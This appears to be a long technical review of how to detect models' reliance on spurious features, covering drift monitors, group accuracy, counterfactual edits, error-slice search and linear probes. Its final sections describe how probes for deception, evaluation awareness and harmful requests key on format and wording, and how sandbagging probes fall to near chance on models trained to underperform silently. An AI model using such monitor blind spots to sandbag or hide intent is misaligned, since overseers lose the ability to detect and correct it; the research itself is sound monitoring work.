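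| Films with a tag | No | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gap and tag agree | No | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| Model B predicts arthritis | No | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B's average confidence | No | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Models A and B disagree | No | 18% | 50% | 18% |
| Model B's accuracy | Yes | 90% | 50% | 75.6% |
| Model B's calibration error | Yes | 0 | 0.40 | 0.144 |
| Model A's accuracy | Yes | 90% | 90% | 90% |

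Without labels, no monitor could detect tagging by eye. Predictions and confidences are computed from the inputs, so they add no new information. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) states that if the distribution of inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of any statistic computed from them. An alarm based on such a statistic goes off as often after the change as before it. Its detection rate therefore equals its false-alarm rate at every threshold, which gives an AUROC of 0.5.

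Sanderink proves a version of this for monitors that pool a score from each prediction, and tests it on a standard set of small photographs. With 10,000 images per batch, the pooled score detected corrupted images with an AUROC of 0.955. When only the labels changed, the AUROC was exactly 0.500.

Some monitoring tools estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence while they wait for labels. The estimate is sound if the model is well calibrated. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, points out that concept drift breaks the calibration the method depends on. For model B, such a tool would report 90% accuracy throughout, even after random tagging, when true accuracy is 50%.

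Solozobov also tested label-free monitors on 590,540 online payments, about 3.5% of them fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple classifier on the first 30 days, and the monitors tracked its inputs, scores and uncertainty over five later 30-day periods. Solozobov imitated covariate drift by adding noise to three input features, and concept drift by relabelling a growing share of the frauds as legitimate without changing the inputs. The combined monitor responded to the noise in all five periods but did not respond to the relabelling in any of them.

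How strongly the monitors responded had little to do with how much performance suffered. Solozobov measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier catches most frauds and most of its alarms are correct. In the first period, the noise pushed the input monitor to its worst possible reading, but the F1 score was 0.179, against 0.178 without the noise. By the last period, relabelling had reduced the F1 score to 0.008, against 0.142 without it, yet every label-free reading was the same as it was without relabelling.

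These results illustrate the theory more than they test it. The monitors could not have responded to the relabelling, because the inputs were identical. Part of the fall in F1 is arithmetic, because fewer payments counted as fraud and so a larger share of the alarms was wrong. The experiment does not measure how often concept drift leaves real inputs unchanged. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that label-free detectors of concept drift assume that inputs and their relation to the labels often change together, which is true of random tagging but not of tagging by eye.

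### Waiting for labels

Once labels arrive, both kinds of tagging show up as changes in accuracy and calibration, and a few labels are enough to detect them. In a sample of 100 labelled films, model B would have got about 90 right, give or take 3, before tagging by eye and about 76 after it.

The problem is the wait for labels, which Solozobov calls the blind period. Banks learn whether a card payment was fraudulent days or weeks later, when customers complain. Clinical outcomes can take months or years. Suppose the hospital sends 50 films a day through model B and gets the specialists' diagnoses after 60 days. By the time the first useful label arrives, the model has diagnosed 3,000 patients. It would normally misdiagnose 300 of them, but it misdiagnoses 732 after tagging by eye and 1,500 after random tagging.

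Labelling everything immediately is unrealistic, but *Time to Retrain?* describes detectors that need labels for only a subset of the data, and proposes one, CDSeer, meant to work even when the inputs don't change. For the knee model, a specialist could similarly examine a small random sample of patients each week. This seems the most direct remedy for the blind period, if the specialist can settle the diagnosis without waiting for the disease to progress.

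Early, incomplete outcomes can also help detect failures. Sanderink studied a naturally occurring failure in which a model that ranks shares by expected return stopped working in some years without any rise in market volatility. Pooled scores of the model's uncertainty separated its good days from its bad ones with an AUROC of about 0.55, close to guessing, while an index based on how well its past rankings had turned out reached 0.72. A monitor that used returns from only part of the forecast period raised the alarm a median of 25 trading days earlier than a slower index of past results. The model covered at most 100 shares from one sector, so the figures may not carry over to other markets.

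Checking labels repeatedly can cause false alarms. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) describes an engineer who tests calibration every day and raises an alarm whenever the result would occur less than 5% of the time by chance. Even if the model never changed, this would set off about 18 false alarms a year. Farran instead multiplies the evidence from successive predictions into a running product and raises an alarm when it reaches 20. If nothing has changed, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the monitoring lasts.

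Farran also notes that error-rate monitors can miss a model that becomes overconfident while its accuracy stays the same. Farran's own method would detect that change, but it still needs outcomes. It also detects only changes in calibration, so it would miss a model that was badly calibrated from the start.

Engineers mostly monitor what they can measure immediately. Naveed and colleagues explain that drift in the inputs and predictions serves as a proxy for performance. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a newer review by some of the same researchers, examined 94 sources, including research papers and the websites of monitoring tools. Drift in the input features was among the most frequently monitored properties. Concept drift was the least, with only two sources, one of which was CDSeer.

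The count of two probably understates engineers' protection, because many of the sources also track predictive performance, which responds to concept drift once labels arrive. But fifteen sources report that labels are late or missing, and only eight offer a way to deal with this, mostly by using proxies. The 2026 review lists the reliability of these proxies as an open problem. There is also little evidence that the tools work. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation and only nine report an evaluation in live use.

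Even prompt and complete labels would show only that a model had got worse, not which feature it uses. Suppose model A's hospital buys a scanner that produces blurrier images, and model A's measurement of the gap then matches the label only 75.6% of the time. Model A's accuracy falls to 75.6% and its calibration error rises to 0.144. These figures are the same as model B's after tagging by eye, even though model A has never used the tag.

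## Output tests that can reveal reliance

Models A and B give different answers for 180 patients in 1,000, but no passive monitor can distinguish them. An auditor can tell them apart without looking inside either, by choosing which answers to compare or by changing the films first. Such behavioural tests include measuring accuracy by group, editing inputs, and searching a model's mistakes for something they have in common.

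### Accuracy by group

Group accuracy is accuracy computed separately for each combination of label and spurious feature. The auditor needs films with known diagnoses and a record of which ones carry a tag. For the 1,000 films in the two-model example, the results are:

| Diagnosis | Tag | Films | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis | Yes | 450 | 90% | 100% |
| Arthritis | No | 50 | 90% | 0% |
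| Healthy | Yes | 50 | 90% | 0% |
| Healthy | No | 450 | 90% | 100% |

Both models still average 90%, but on the 100 films where the tag points to the wrong diagnosis, model A gets 90 right and model B gets none. Researchers usually report the lowest figure in such a table, which is called the worst-group accuracy.

The standard benchmark for this measure is the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds have an ocean or lake behind them and 95% of the landbirds have a forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

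A ResNet-50 trained in the usual way had an average accuracy of 97.3%, but its accuracy on its worst group was 60.0%. The average weights each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that data, so a model could misclassify all of them and still average 98.8%. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the data, the average fell only to 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7%.

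The auditor also needs images that the network was not trained on. The fully trained ResNet-50 had 100% accuracy on every group in its training data, including the 56 waterbirds on land.

Low accuracy in one group doesn't prove that the model relies on the feature that defines the group. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) examined the errors of a different kind of network on Waterbirds. The network classified about 80% of the landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone did not determine its answers. One cluster of errors involved landbirds that the network had misclassified as medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds, and the water and the apparent size together seem to have caused these errors. Group accuracy by background would have shown a moderate drop but not a connection to size.

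High worst-group accuracy can mislead too, because a group may contain very different cases, such as the many species in *Waterbirds* groups. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), one training method did well on the original benchmark, but its worst-group accuracy dropped by about 34.7% when the mix of species in the smallest group changed.

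Somebody also has to label the groups. *ShortcutProbe* points out that this takes expertise and a lot of work, and that the labels often miss subtle cues, such as particular pixels the model relies on.

### Too few counterexamples

Measuring group accuracy reliably requires enough counterexamples to the correlation, meaning films on which the tag points to the wrong diagnosis. Sagawa and colleagues ensured they had enough by making a balanced test set, in which landbirds and waterbirds each appeared equally often on land and on water. They could do this only because they composed the images themselves, whereas a hospital is limited to films of the patients it gets.

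If the tag matches the diagnosis 99% of the time, 1,000 test films include about 10 counterexamples. Ten are enough to show that model B relies on the tag, since it gets all of them wrong, while model A gets about nine right. Partial reliance is harder to detect. A model that is right on 60% of counterexamples in the long run has about a one-in-six chance of getting at least eight of the ten right. To estimate its accuracy on counterexamples to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence, the auditor would need about 1,000 counterexamples, and so about 100,000 films.

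If the tag always matches the diagnosis, no number of films can reveal whether the classifier relies on the tag. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) created a perfect correlation of this kind by removing the counterexamples from the Waterbirds training data. A classifier trained on the remaining images scored 43.2% on its worst group. The researchers could measure this because their test images included the missing combinations. An engineer whose test images came from the same one-sided source as the training data would have no such images.

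### Editing the input

The auditor can create the missing cases with counterfactual edits. She takes each of the 1,000 films, erases the tag if there is one and adds it if there isn't, and runs both models again. Model B's answer changes on all 1,000 films, and model A's on none. This test doesn't require diagnoses, and it works even if every original film has either both the tag and the disease or neither. But the auditor must suspect the tag and be able to change it without changing much else.

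Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, applied the idea to photographs of everyday scenes. They used COCO, a dataset that includes an outline of every labelled object, so a program can cover any of these objects with a grey box. To test whether a classifier used people to detect tennis rackets, they covered the people but not the racket in photographs that contained both. The classifier's prediction about the racket changed 63% of the time.

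Their program runs this test on every pair of object types and ranks the results. With 50 types, there would be 2,450 pairs, since hiding people to test for rackets differs from hiding rackets to test for people. The program can also find cases where one object counts against another, as when a model learns that a cat in the picture means there is no tie. It does not determine which patterns are spurious, so a person has to review the top of the list.

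A grey box could itself change the answer, as could the rectangle left by an erased tag. Plumb and colleagues also compared unedited photographs, and the classifier detected 86.6% of the rackets in pictures with people and 41.2% of those in pictures without. This comparison avoids grey boxes but has a different weakness, since a racket that nobody is holding may be smaller or partly hidden. The two results together are stronger evidence of reliance than either alone.

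The boxes become a bigger problem if engineers train on the edited pictures. In this test, every picture with a grey box contains a racket, so a model retrained on these pictures could learn that grey boxes mean rackets.

Păduraru and colleagues used newly generated images, rather than edited photographs, to test a classifier built on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. The classifier recognised the bird in all of 1,000 generated pictures of a peafowl. When the pictures showed a peafowl with firemen, it recognised the bird in only 5.3% and labelled 93.4% "fire truck". The plain peafowl pictures are a control, showing that the classifier works on generated images.

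Another of their tests shows how easily a new picture can change more than one feature. The researchers suspected that shrimp would make the classifier answer "American lobster", so they asked the generator for "shrimp and pasta near a Bernese Mountain Dog". The classifier recognised the dog in 10.6% of these pictures, down from 99.8%. It answered "American lobster" for only 37.2% of them, so more than half of the lost predictions went to other labels. The pasta, or something else in the scene, probably also mattered. The 89-point fall therefore overstates how strongly the classifier associates shrimp with lobsters.

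### Automated edits for text

Text is easier to edit than images, and Ravuru and Srivastava automate the whole process in UNMASK, from suspicion to test:

1. A language model reads 5,000 training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that are associated with a label, and a second test on separate examples weeds out flukes.
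3. The program checks examples that contain the pattern but have a different label. If the classifier predicts the associated label unusually often on these, the pattern goes on to the next step.
4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a language model from another family checks that the correct label has not changed.
5. The program compares the classifier's predictions before and after. It counts the pattern as one that the classifier relies on if the probability of the associated label falls significantly, by more than 3 percentage points on average.

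On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, ten patterns passed the statistical tests. The edits confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same result in all three training runs. The patterns included some that were already suspected, such as heavy word overlap between the two sentences and negation in the second.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tested classifiers that detect toxic online comments. When the edits removed co-occurring patterns together, the test showed BERT relying on all ten candidate patterns. In a stricter version, each edit removed one pattern and kept the others, and the test showed reliance on only nine. The tenth had appeared to have an effect only because other patterns were removed with it.

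The language model's proposals were better than a list of the single words most associated with toxicity. The top ten words were all insults, while UNMASK found patterns that mention six of the eight demographic groups labelled in the dataset. But UNMASK can only test patterns that fit into a line of code, which rules out many cues of topic and style.

### Searching the mistakes

An auditor with no particular suspicion can start from the model's errors and look for what they share. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, do this with a method called Bias-to-Text, or B2T. For each class, a captioning model describes the misclassified images, and a program extracts the words that recur in the captions. Many of these, such as "bird", are no help because they fit the correctly classified images equally well. B2T therefore uses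 CLIP to score how much better a keyword *a* matches the wrong images than the correct ones:

$$s(a) = \mathrm{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \mathrm{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}})$$

Here sim is the average similarity between the word and the images in each set. Among waterbirds, "bird" scores −0.09 and "bamboo forest" scores 3.61, which correctly suggests that the classifier struggles with waterbirds on land.

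The same comparison separates models A and B, because only model B's errors are associated with the tag. Model B misses 50 arthritic knees, none of which has a tag, while all those it catches have one. Model A also misses 50, but 90% of them have a tag, the same share as among those it catches.

A keyword describes the cases the model gets wrong, so it often names the opposite of the feature the model uses. In a set of celebrity portraits, B2T returns the keyword "man" for the blond people a classifier fails to recognise as blond. The classifier has presumably learned to associate blond hair with women.

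Not every cluster of errors comes from a spurious feature. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, B2T finds that ants on flowers tend to be mistaken for bees, which suggests reliance on flowers. It also finds the keyword "bee" among images labelled "fly", but those images show bees and are mislabelled. When a classifier fails on squat toilets, Kim and colleagues suggest that it is unfamiliar with them. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) uses a benchmark of 886 test cases that includes groups of errors caused by rarity and by wrong labels as well as by correlations.

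B2T also depends on informative captions. Kim and colleagues warn that captioning models trained on web images may produce uninformative descriptions of medical scans. If the caption for every film were "an X-ray of a knee", the tag would never appear in the captions.

Other methods group the images first and name the groups afterwards, if at all. Researchers call such a group an error slice. *HiBug2* (2025), which presents one of these methods, reports that the field has no standard evaluation, partly because nobody knows the true list of error slices for a real model. Konforti and colleagues instead used datasets with known correlations, and checked whether each method found the groups where the correlation fails. For each known group, they took the discovered slice that matched it best and counted how many of its ten most typical images belonged to the group. The scores for an ordinary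 network on Waterbirds were:

| Method | How it forms slices | Share of the ten images that belong |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | CLIP's representations, combined with the model's errors | 0.53 |
| GEORGE | Clusters of the model's own activations within each class | 0.34 |
| *HiBug2* | Combinations of descriptive tags | 0.25 |
| Spotlight | Regions of the model's activations where its loss is high | 0.05 |
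| k-means | Clusters of similar activations, ignoring errors | 0.05 |

Even the best method filled about half of the ten places correctly. The score also overstates what an auditor could achieve, because it uses the known groups to pick the best slice, and an auditor looking for an unknown feature cannot do that. Domino did better on the other datasets, with scores up to 0.75, except on a set of handwritten digits, where it reached 0.44. GEORGE and Spotlight also need the model's activations, so they are not purely tests of outputs.

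Konforti and colleagues' own method scored 0.78 and 0.83 on Waterbirds, but it works only for networks that first predict a list of named concepts and then compute the label from them. They also show that explanations from other methods can be misleading. For one group of misclassified women's faces, B2T produced the keyword "native" and Domino produced "man".

All these methods need counterexamples in the held-out data, because relying on a spurious feature causes mistakes only when the feature points to the wrong answer. If the tag always matches the diagnosis, model B makes no mistakes, so there are none to caption or cluster. Păduraru and colleagues say that benchmarks such as Waterbirds contain such counterexamples but that more general datasets rarely do. ImageNet has about 50 validation images per class, which are unlikely to include a peafowl among firemen. BEE, the method Păduraru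 and colleagues propose, therefore examines the classifier's weights instead.

### Testing many suspicions

The requirements of the tests can be set side by side:

| Test | Correct labels | A suspected feature | Counterexamples in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group accuracy | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Counterfactual edits | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Searching the mistakes | Needed | Not needed | Needed |

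Without counterexamples, somebody has to suspect the right feature to test for reliance on it. But if a language model can propose features and edit the inputs, an auditor can test a long list of features instead of having to guess the right one.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven language models on decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. For each task, another language model read 30 applications and proposed features that might sway the decision. It then wrote two versions of many applications, one that made the feature prominent and one that removed it. The researchers looked only for influences that the models did not cite in their written reasoning. They found 52, at a total cost of $5,043, or about $97 each. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application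 associated the applicant with a minority religion.

To decide whether an effect is real, they used McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs where the decision changes. If *n*₊ applications succeed only with the feature and *n*₋ only without it, the test statistic is

$$\frac{(n_+ - n_-)^2}{n_+ + n_-}$$

Suppose that 60 of 1,000 loan applications succeed only with a woman's name and 30 only with a man's. The difference is 3 percentage points, and the test statistic is 30²/90 = 10. Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 0.16% of the time, which is convincing if only one suspected feature is tested.

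However, an auditor who tests 100 suspected features at the usual 5% threshold should expect about five false alarms even if the model relies on none of them. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide the threshold by the number of features tested. For 100 features it becomes 0.05%, and the difference of 3 points no longer passes. With 2,500 applications and the same rates, the statistic rises to 25 and the difference passes easily. So testing more features requires more data to detect small effects. When the researchers tested 281 features on one model, a preference for women of 2.2 percentage points did not pass, although chance would produce such a result only 0.3% of the time.

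The test also measures only the net effect. Random changes in the model's answers should go in both directions equally often, so they tend to cancel out. But if a feature helps 60 applicants and harms 60 others, the statistic is zero, even though the feature changed the outcome in 120 cases.

To see how much the procedure misses, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour particular features. The procedure detected 34 of the 40 planted biases. It missed the other six because a check on the model's reasoning wrongly concluded that the model had cited the feature. Poor edits were a more common obstacle. An automatic quality check discarded 42% of the proposed features because their edits also changed something else.

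Being able to test many guesses easily weakens the objection that edits require a lucky guess, at least for text. The objection still partly holds, because Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure cannot test a feature that the language model never proposes. A language model asked about X-rays might well propose the hospital tag, because researchers have written about such markers. It is much less likely to propose a faint pattern left in the images by one hospital's scanner if nobody has noticed it.

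## What a probe measures, and when it reads the wrong thing

An auditor who suspects that a network relies on the hospital tag can also examine its activations, without editing any films. She trains a probe to predict from them whether a film has a tag. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes to study what each layer of a network contributes. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, counts probing among the prominent ways to analyse language models.

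### Building a linear probe

The auditor starts with films whose status she knows, say 500 with a tag and 500 without. She runs each film through the finished network and records the activations at one layer, which gives her a vector *h* for each film. The network itself does not change. She then fits a logistic regression to 800 of these vectors. It estimates the probability of a tag as

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

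where *w* contains one weight for each activation and *b* is a constant. With *y* = 1 for a tagged film and 0 for an untagged one, the fitting procedure looks for the *w* and *b* that minimise the average of

$$-\big[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

which is large when the probe gives the correct answer a low probability. Finally, she tests the probe on the other 200 films.

Suppose the layer had only two activations, and the fit gave them weights of 1.5 and −1, with *b* = −0.5. A film with activations 2 and 1 would get a total of 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, which the logistic function converts into a probability of about 82%.

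Real layers are much wider. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on 450 prompts, using layers with 3,584 to 5,120 activations. With more weights than examples, a probe can fit its training data perfectly without learning anything general. In *Probing the Probes*, probes trained on 50 images with an object and 50 without it fit their training data perfectly for all 148 kinds of object in the study, but averaged about 81% on new images.

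The test inputs should not be near-copies of the training inputs. Tsatsos's probes detect harmful requests and were trained on XSTest, which matches unsafe prompts with safe ones that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?" Tsatsos held out each matched group in turn, so the probe was always tested on a kind of prompt it had not seen in training. An auditor with several films of the same patient should likewise put them all in the training set or all in the test set.

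### Choosing a layer and a position

Researchers often train a probe at every layer and keep the best. If they choose it by its score on the test data, that score will be too high, because the best of 40 results is partly due to luck. Tsatsos therefore chose the layer using only the training groups. The choice was not very stable. In one model, it ranged from layer 27 to 45, depending on which group was held out.

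The 2016 paper found that classes become easier to separate linearly in deeper layers. But *Probing the Probes* warns that probes on later layers may match the intended concept less well even as they classify more accurately, so higher accuracy does not necessarily make a deep layer the better choice.

Probing a language model requires a second choice, which token to use, because the model computes a separate vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a representation of truth using statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada." They first swapped activations between true and false statements to see which positions affected whether the model judged a statement true, and on that basis chose the punctuation mark at the end of the sentence. When they used the last word instead, statements ending in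 the same word, such as "China", sometimes clustered together whether or not they were true.

There is no standard choice of which tokens a probe should use. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that some deception probes use only the final token and others use the whole response. Averaging over a long response can dilute the signal from one short lie. But these choices may matter less than how researchers prompt the model. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 deception probes and attributes 70.6% of the variance in their performance to the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. The training data, the layer and the way of combining tokens each account for much less.

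### The difference in means

A simpler kind of probe needs no fitting procedure. The auditor averages the activations of the tagged films, averages those of the untagged films, and subtracts:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

To classify a new film, she computes θ · *h* and checks whether the result is closer to the value for the tagged average or the untagged one.

This direction can differ from the one that logistic regression finds. Suppose an untagged film of average brightness has the activations (0, 0). A tag adds 2 to the first activation and nothing to the second, while extra brightness adds the same amount to both. If brightness varies equally in both groups, their means differ by (2, 0), which is the effect of the tag. Logistic regression can classify better by subtracting the second activation from the first, which cancels brightness and leaves 2 for every tagged film and 0 for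 every untagged one. Its weights then point along (1, −1), although the tag moves the activations along (1, 0).

Marks and Tegmark describe this problem and offer a correction for when the main goal is accuracy on similar data. They multiply θ by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together within each group. In the example, this would tilt the direction toward (1, −1). The uncorrected direction is more useful for changing the activations and watching the output.

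Rare exceptions have little effect on the difference in means. If 99 of 100 tagged films are also dark, the one bright film hardly moves the average, whereas logistic regression can shift its boundary to account for it. *Probing the Probes* found that difference-in-means probes did well with little data but, unlike logistic regression probes, did not become more accurate with more.

### What a high score shows

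If the auditor's probe correctly classifies 95% of a set of new films, half of them tagged, then a weighted sum of that layer's activations is enough to predict the tag on similar films, so the layer encodes the tag or something that goes with it. The score does not show that the knee model uses this information. A low score is only limited evidence that the layer doesn't encode the tag, because it might do so in a way that no single weighted sum can capture.

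The auditor could try a more expressive probe, such as a small neural network. But *linear vs non linear probes for interpretability* argues that a positive result from such a probe is weaker evidence about the model and stronger evidence about the probe. In the extreme case, a large network trained on the raw pixels would find the tag easily, but this would reveal nothing about the knee model.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this problem. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict whether each word was a noun, a verb or one of 43 other parts of speech. They also made a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising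 its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the largest can memorise nearly everything, so its 0.1-point lead over the linear probe is weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar in a complicated form. Layers can also rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. Linear probes scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but their selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4 against 26.0. The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may come from making individual words easier to identify.

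*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this control because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task. The control then rewards pure memorisation and bears little resemblance to natural language, so the two accuracies do not measure comparable skills.

Later researchers have adapted the idea to other cues. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will succeed in a patching test. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the original labels beat this control for all 50 combinations of task and layer in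 the main analysis, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other, so position alone cannot explain their scores.

### When a cue comes with the label

A control with random labels cannot reveal that a probe relies on a cue that predicts the real label. Suppose all the tagged films come from a portable scanner that makes darker images. A probe that detects only darkness would be perfect on these films, and just as good on new films from the same hospital. The auditor would think the probe had detected the tag, when it was relying on a spurious feature, the same problem she was trying to detect in the knee model.

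For a difference-in-means probe, simple algebra shows which feature wins. Let the tag shift the activations by a vector *a* and darkness shift them by *d*, and assume that the two effects add. Since every tagged film in the training data is dark and every untagged one is bright, the probe's direction is *a* + *d*. A bright film with a tag lies at (*a* − *d*)/2 from the midpoint between the two groups, so its score relative to the threshold is

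$$(a+d)\cdot\frac{a-d}{2} = \frac{\lVert a\rVert^2 - \lVert d\rVert^2}{2}$$

If the tag shifts the activations by a length of 2 and darkness shifts them by a length of 3, the score is (4 − 9)/2 = −2.5, and the probe labels the film "no tag". The label depends on which feature shifts the activations more. We can call the length of a feature's shift its strength for the probe.

A feature can affect a probe and the model to different degrees. The probe is trained on fixed activations, whereas training or fine-tuning a network also changes the layers that produce them. The network's readout layer can also ignore a large shift in the activations and respond to a small one. If the auditor's probe responds to darkness instead of the tag, she cannot conclude that the knee model does too.

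*Probing the Probes* tested how accurate a probe could be using only such cues, in a ResNet-50 that classifies everyday photographs. The researchers first trained an ordinary probe to detect, say, horses. They then collected photographs without horses that this probe had mistaken for horses, and trained a second probe to detect those, with no horses in its training images. Averaged over the 148 concepts, the second probes classified 74% of new images correctly, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two probes for each concept also had similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The probes for "sink" and "toilet", which tend to appear in similar scenes, had a cosine of 0.44.

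These figures don't show that most of an ordinary probe's success is spurious, because the second probe can also learn features that do belong to horses. For example, a photograph that the first probe mistakes for a horse may show a cow, which has legs and fur like a horse. In a second experiment, the researchers tested the effect of backgrounds directly by replacing those in the test images with random ones. The ordinary probes' scores fell from 82.9% to 55.1%, though some of this drop could come from the artificial look of the edited pictures.

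Probes trained to match the outline of the object lost much less accuracy, falling from 63.3% to 59.0%, but they were far less accurate to begin with. Maps of what influenced the ordinary probes also highlighted the object's surroundings. The "car" probe responded to road, and the "building" probe responded to the upper corners of the image, perhaps as a sign of sky.

### Separating the property from the cue

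The most direct remedy is to collect examples that have the property without the cue, or the cue without the property. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for probes that supposedly detect whether a language model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, but benchmark questions have a distinctive format, often with four lettered options.

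Devbunova had a language model rewrite user requests in benchmark format, and used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as evaluation prompts without that format. The benchmark questions were originally about twice as long as the user requests, so Devbunova also selected requests that matched the questions in length. The table shows how often two probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled each kind of prompt "evaluation".

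| Prompts | Context | Format | Usual training | Training on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue openings | Evaluation | Free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | Ordinary use | Free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten user requests | Ordinary use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe's predictions almost always tracked the format. Rewriting the user requests in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark format, had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than writing style.

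The second probe's success is harder to interpret because its test prompts came from the same four collections as its training prompts, so it may have learned to recognise the collections rather than a general notion of evaluation. The dialogue openings are also only a rough stand-in for a test in conversational form. Still, the experiment shows that the first probe failed because of its training data, since the same activations contained enough information to separate the prompts by context.

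When every example of a property comes from a single source, no analysis of those examples can separate the property from the source. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, took examples of three kinds of reasoning, each from its own benchmark. A probe on the language model Qwen3-14B identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. After the researchers removed everything that the source, the number of answer options and the response length could linearly predict, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance.

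Sahoo and colleagues' evidence does not establish their conclusion that the format explains the probe's entire success. Each benchmark represented exactly one kind of reasoning, so removing the differences between benchmarks also removes the average differences between kinds of reasoning. The probe would have fallen to chance even if the model represented those differences. The experiment shows that a perfect score on such data is uninformative, but not whether the model distinguishes the three kinds. Testing that would require several kinds of reasoning within the same benchmark format.

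### Removing the evidence from the text

An auditor who suspects that a probe relies on particular words can replace them and check whether its score changes. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this in *False Sense of Security* with probes for harmful requests. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified the original requests almost perfectly but labelled only 8% to 37% of the harmless versions as harmless. After GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions, probes trained with ordinary instructions as their benign examples labelled 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes had evidently learned to associate a certain way of phrasing requests with harm.

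The researchers also tested the probes on safe prompts that contain alarming words, such as the one about the Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these as malicious, so they depended on trigger words as well as phrasing.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a study from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, applies the idea to a model's own behaviour. It covers sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, as well as sycophancy and bias. Often the text gives the behaviour away. The system prompt may tell the model to do badly, or the model may write in its reasoning that it will. When the researchers filtered out such passages, the probes did worse. They also trained models to show the behaviour without ever mentioning it:

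| Behaviour | AUROC with the text left in | AUROC on models that never mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 |

An AUROC of 0.51 is barely better than chance. The silent models had extra training, which may have changed their activations in other ways, so the missing text may not explain the whole difference. But the result still matters for choosing between a probe and an output monitor. If a model writes that it intends to fail, an output monitor can catch it too. Probes would be most useful when the model doesn't write this, and these probes did much worse in that case.

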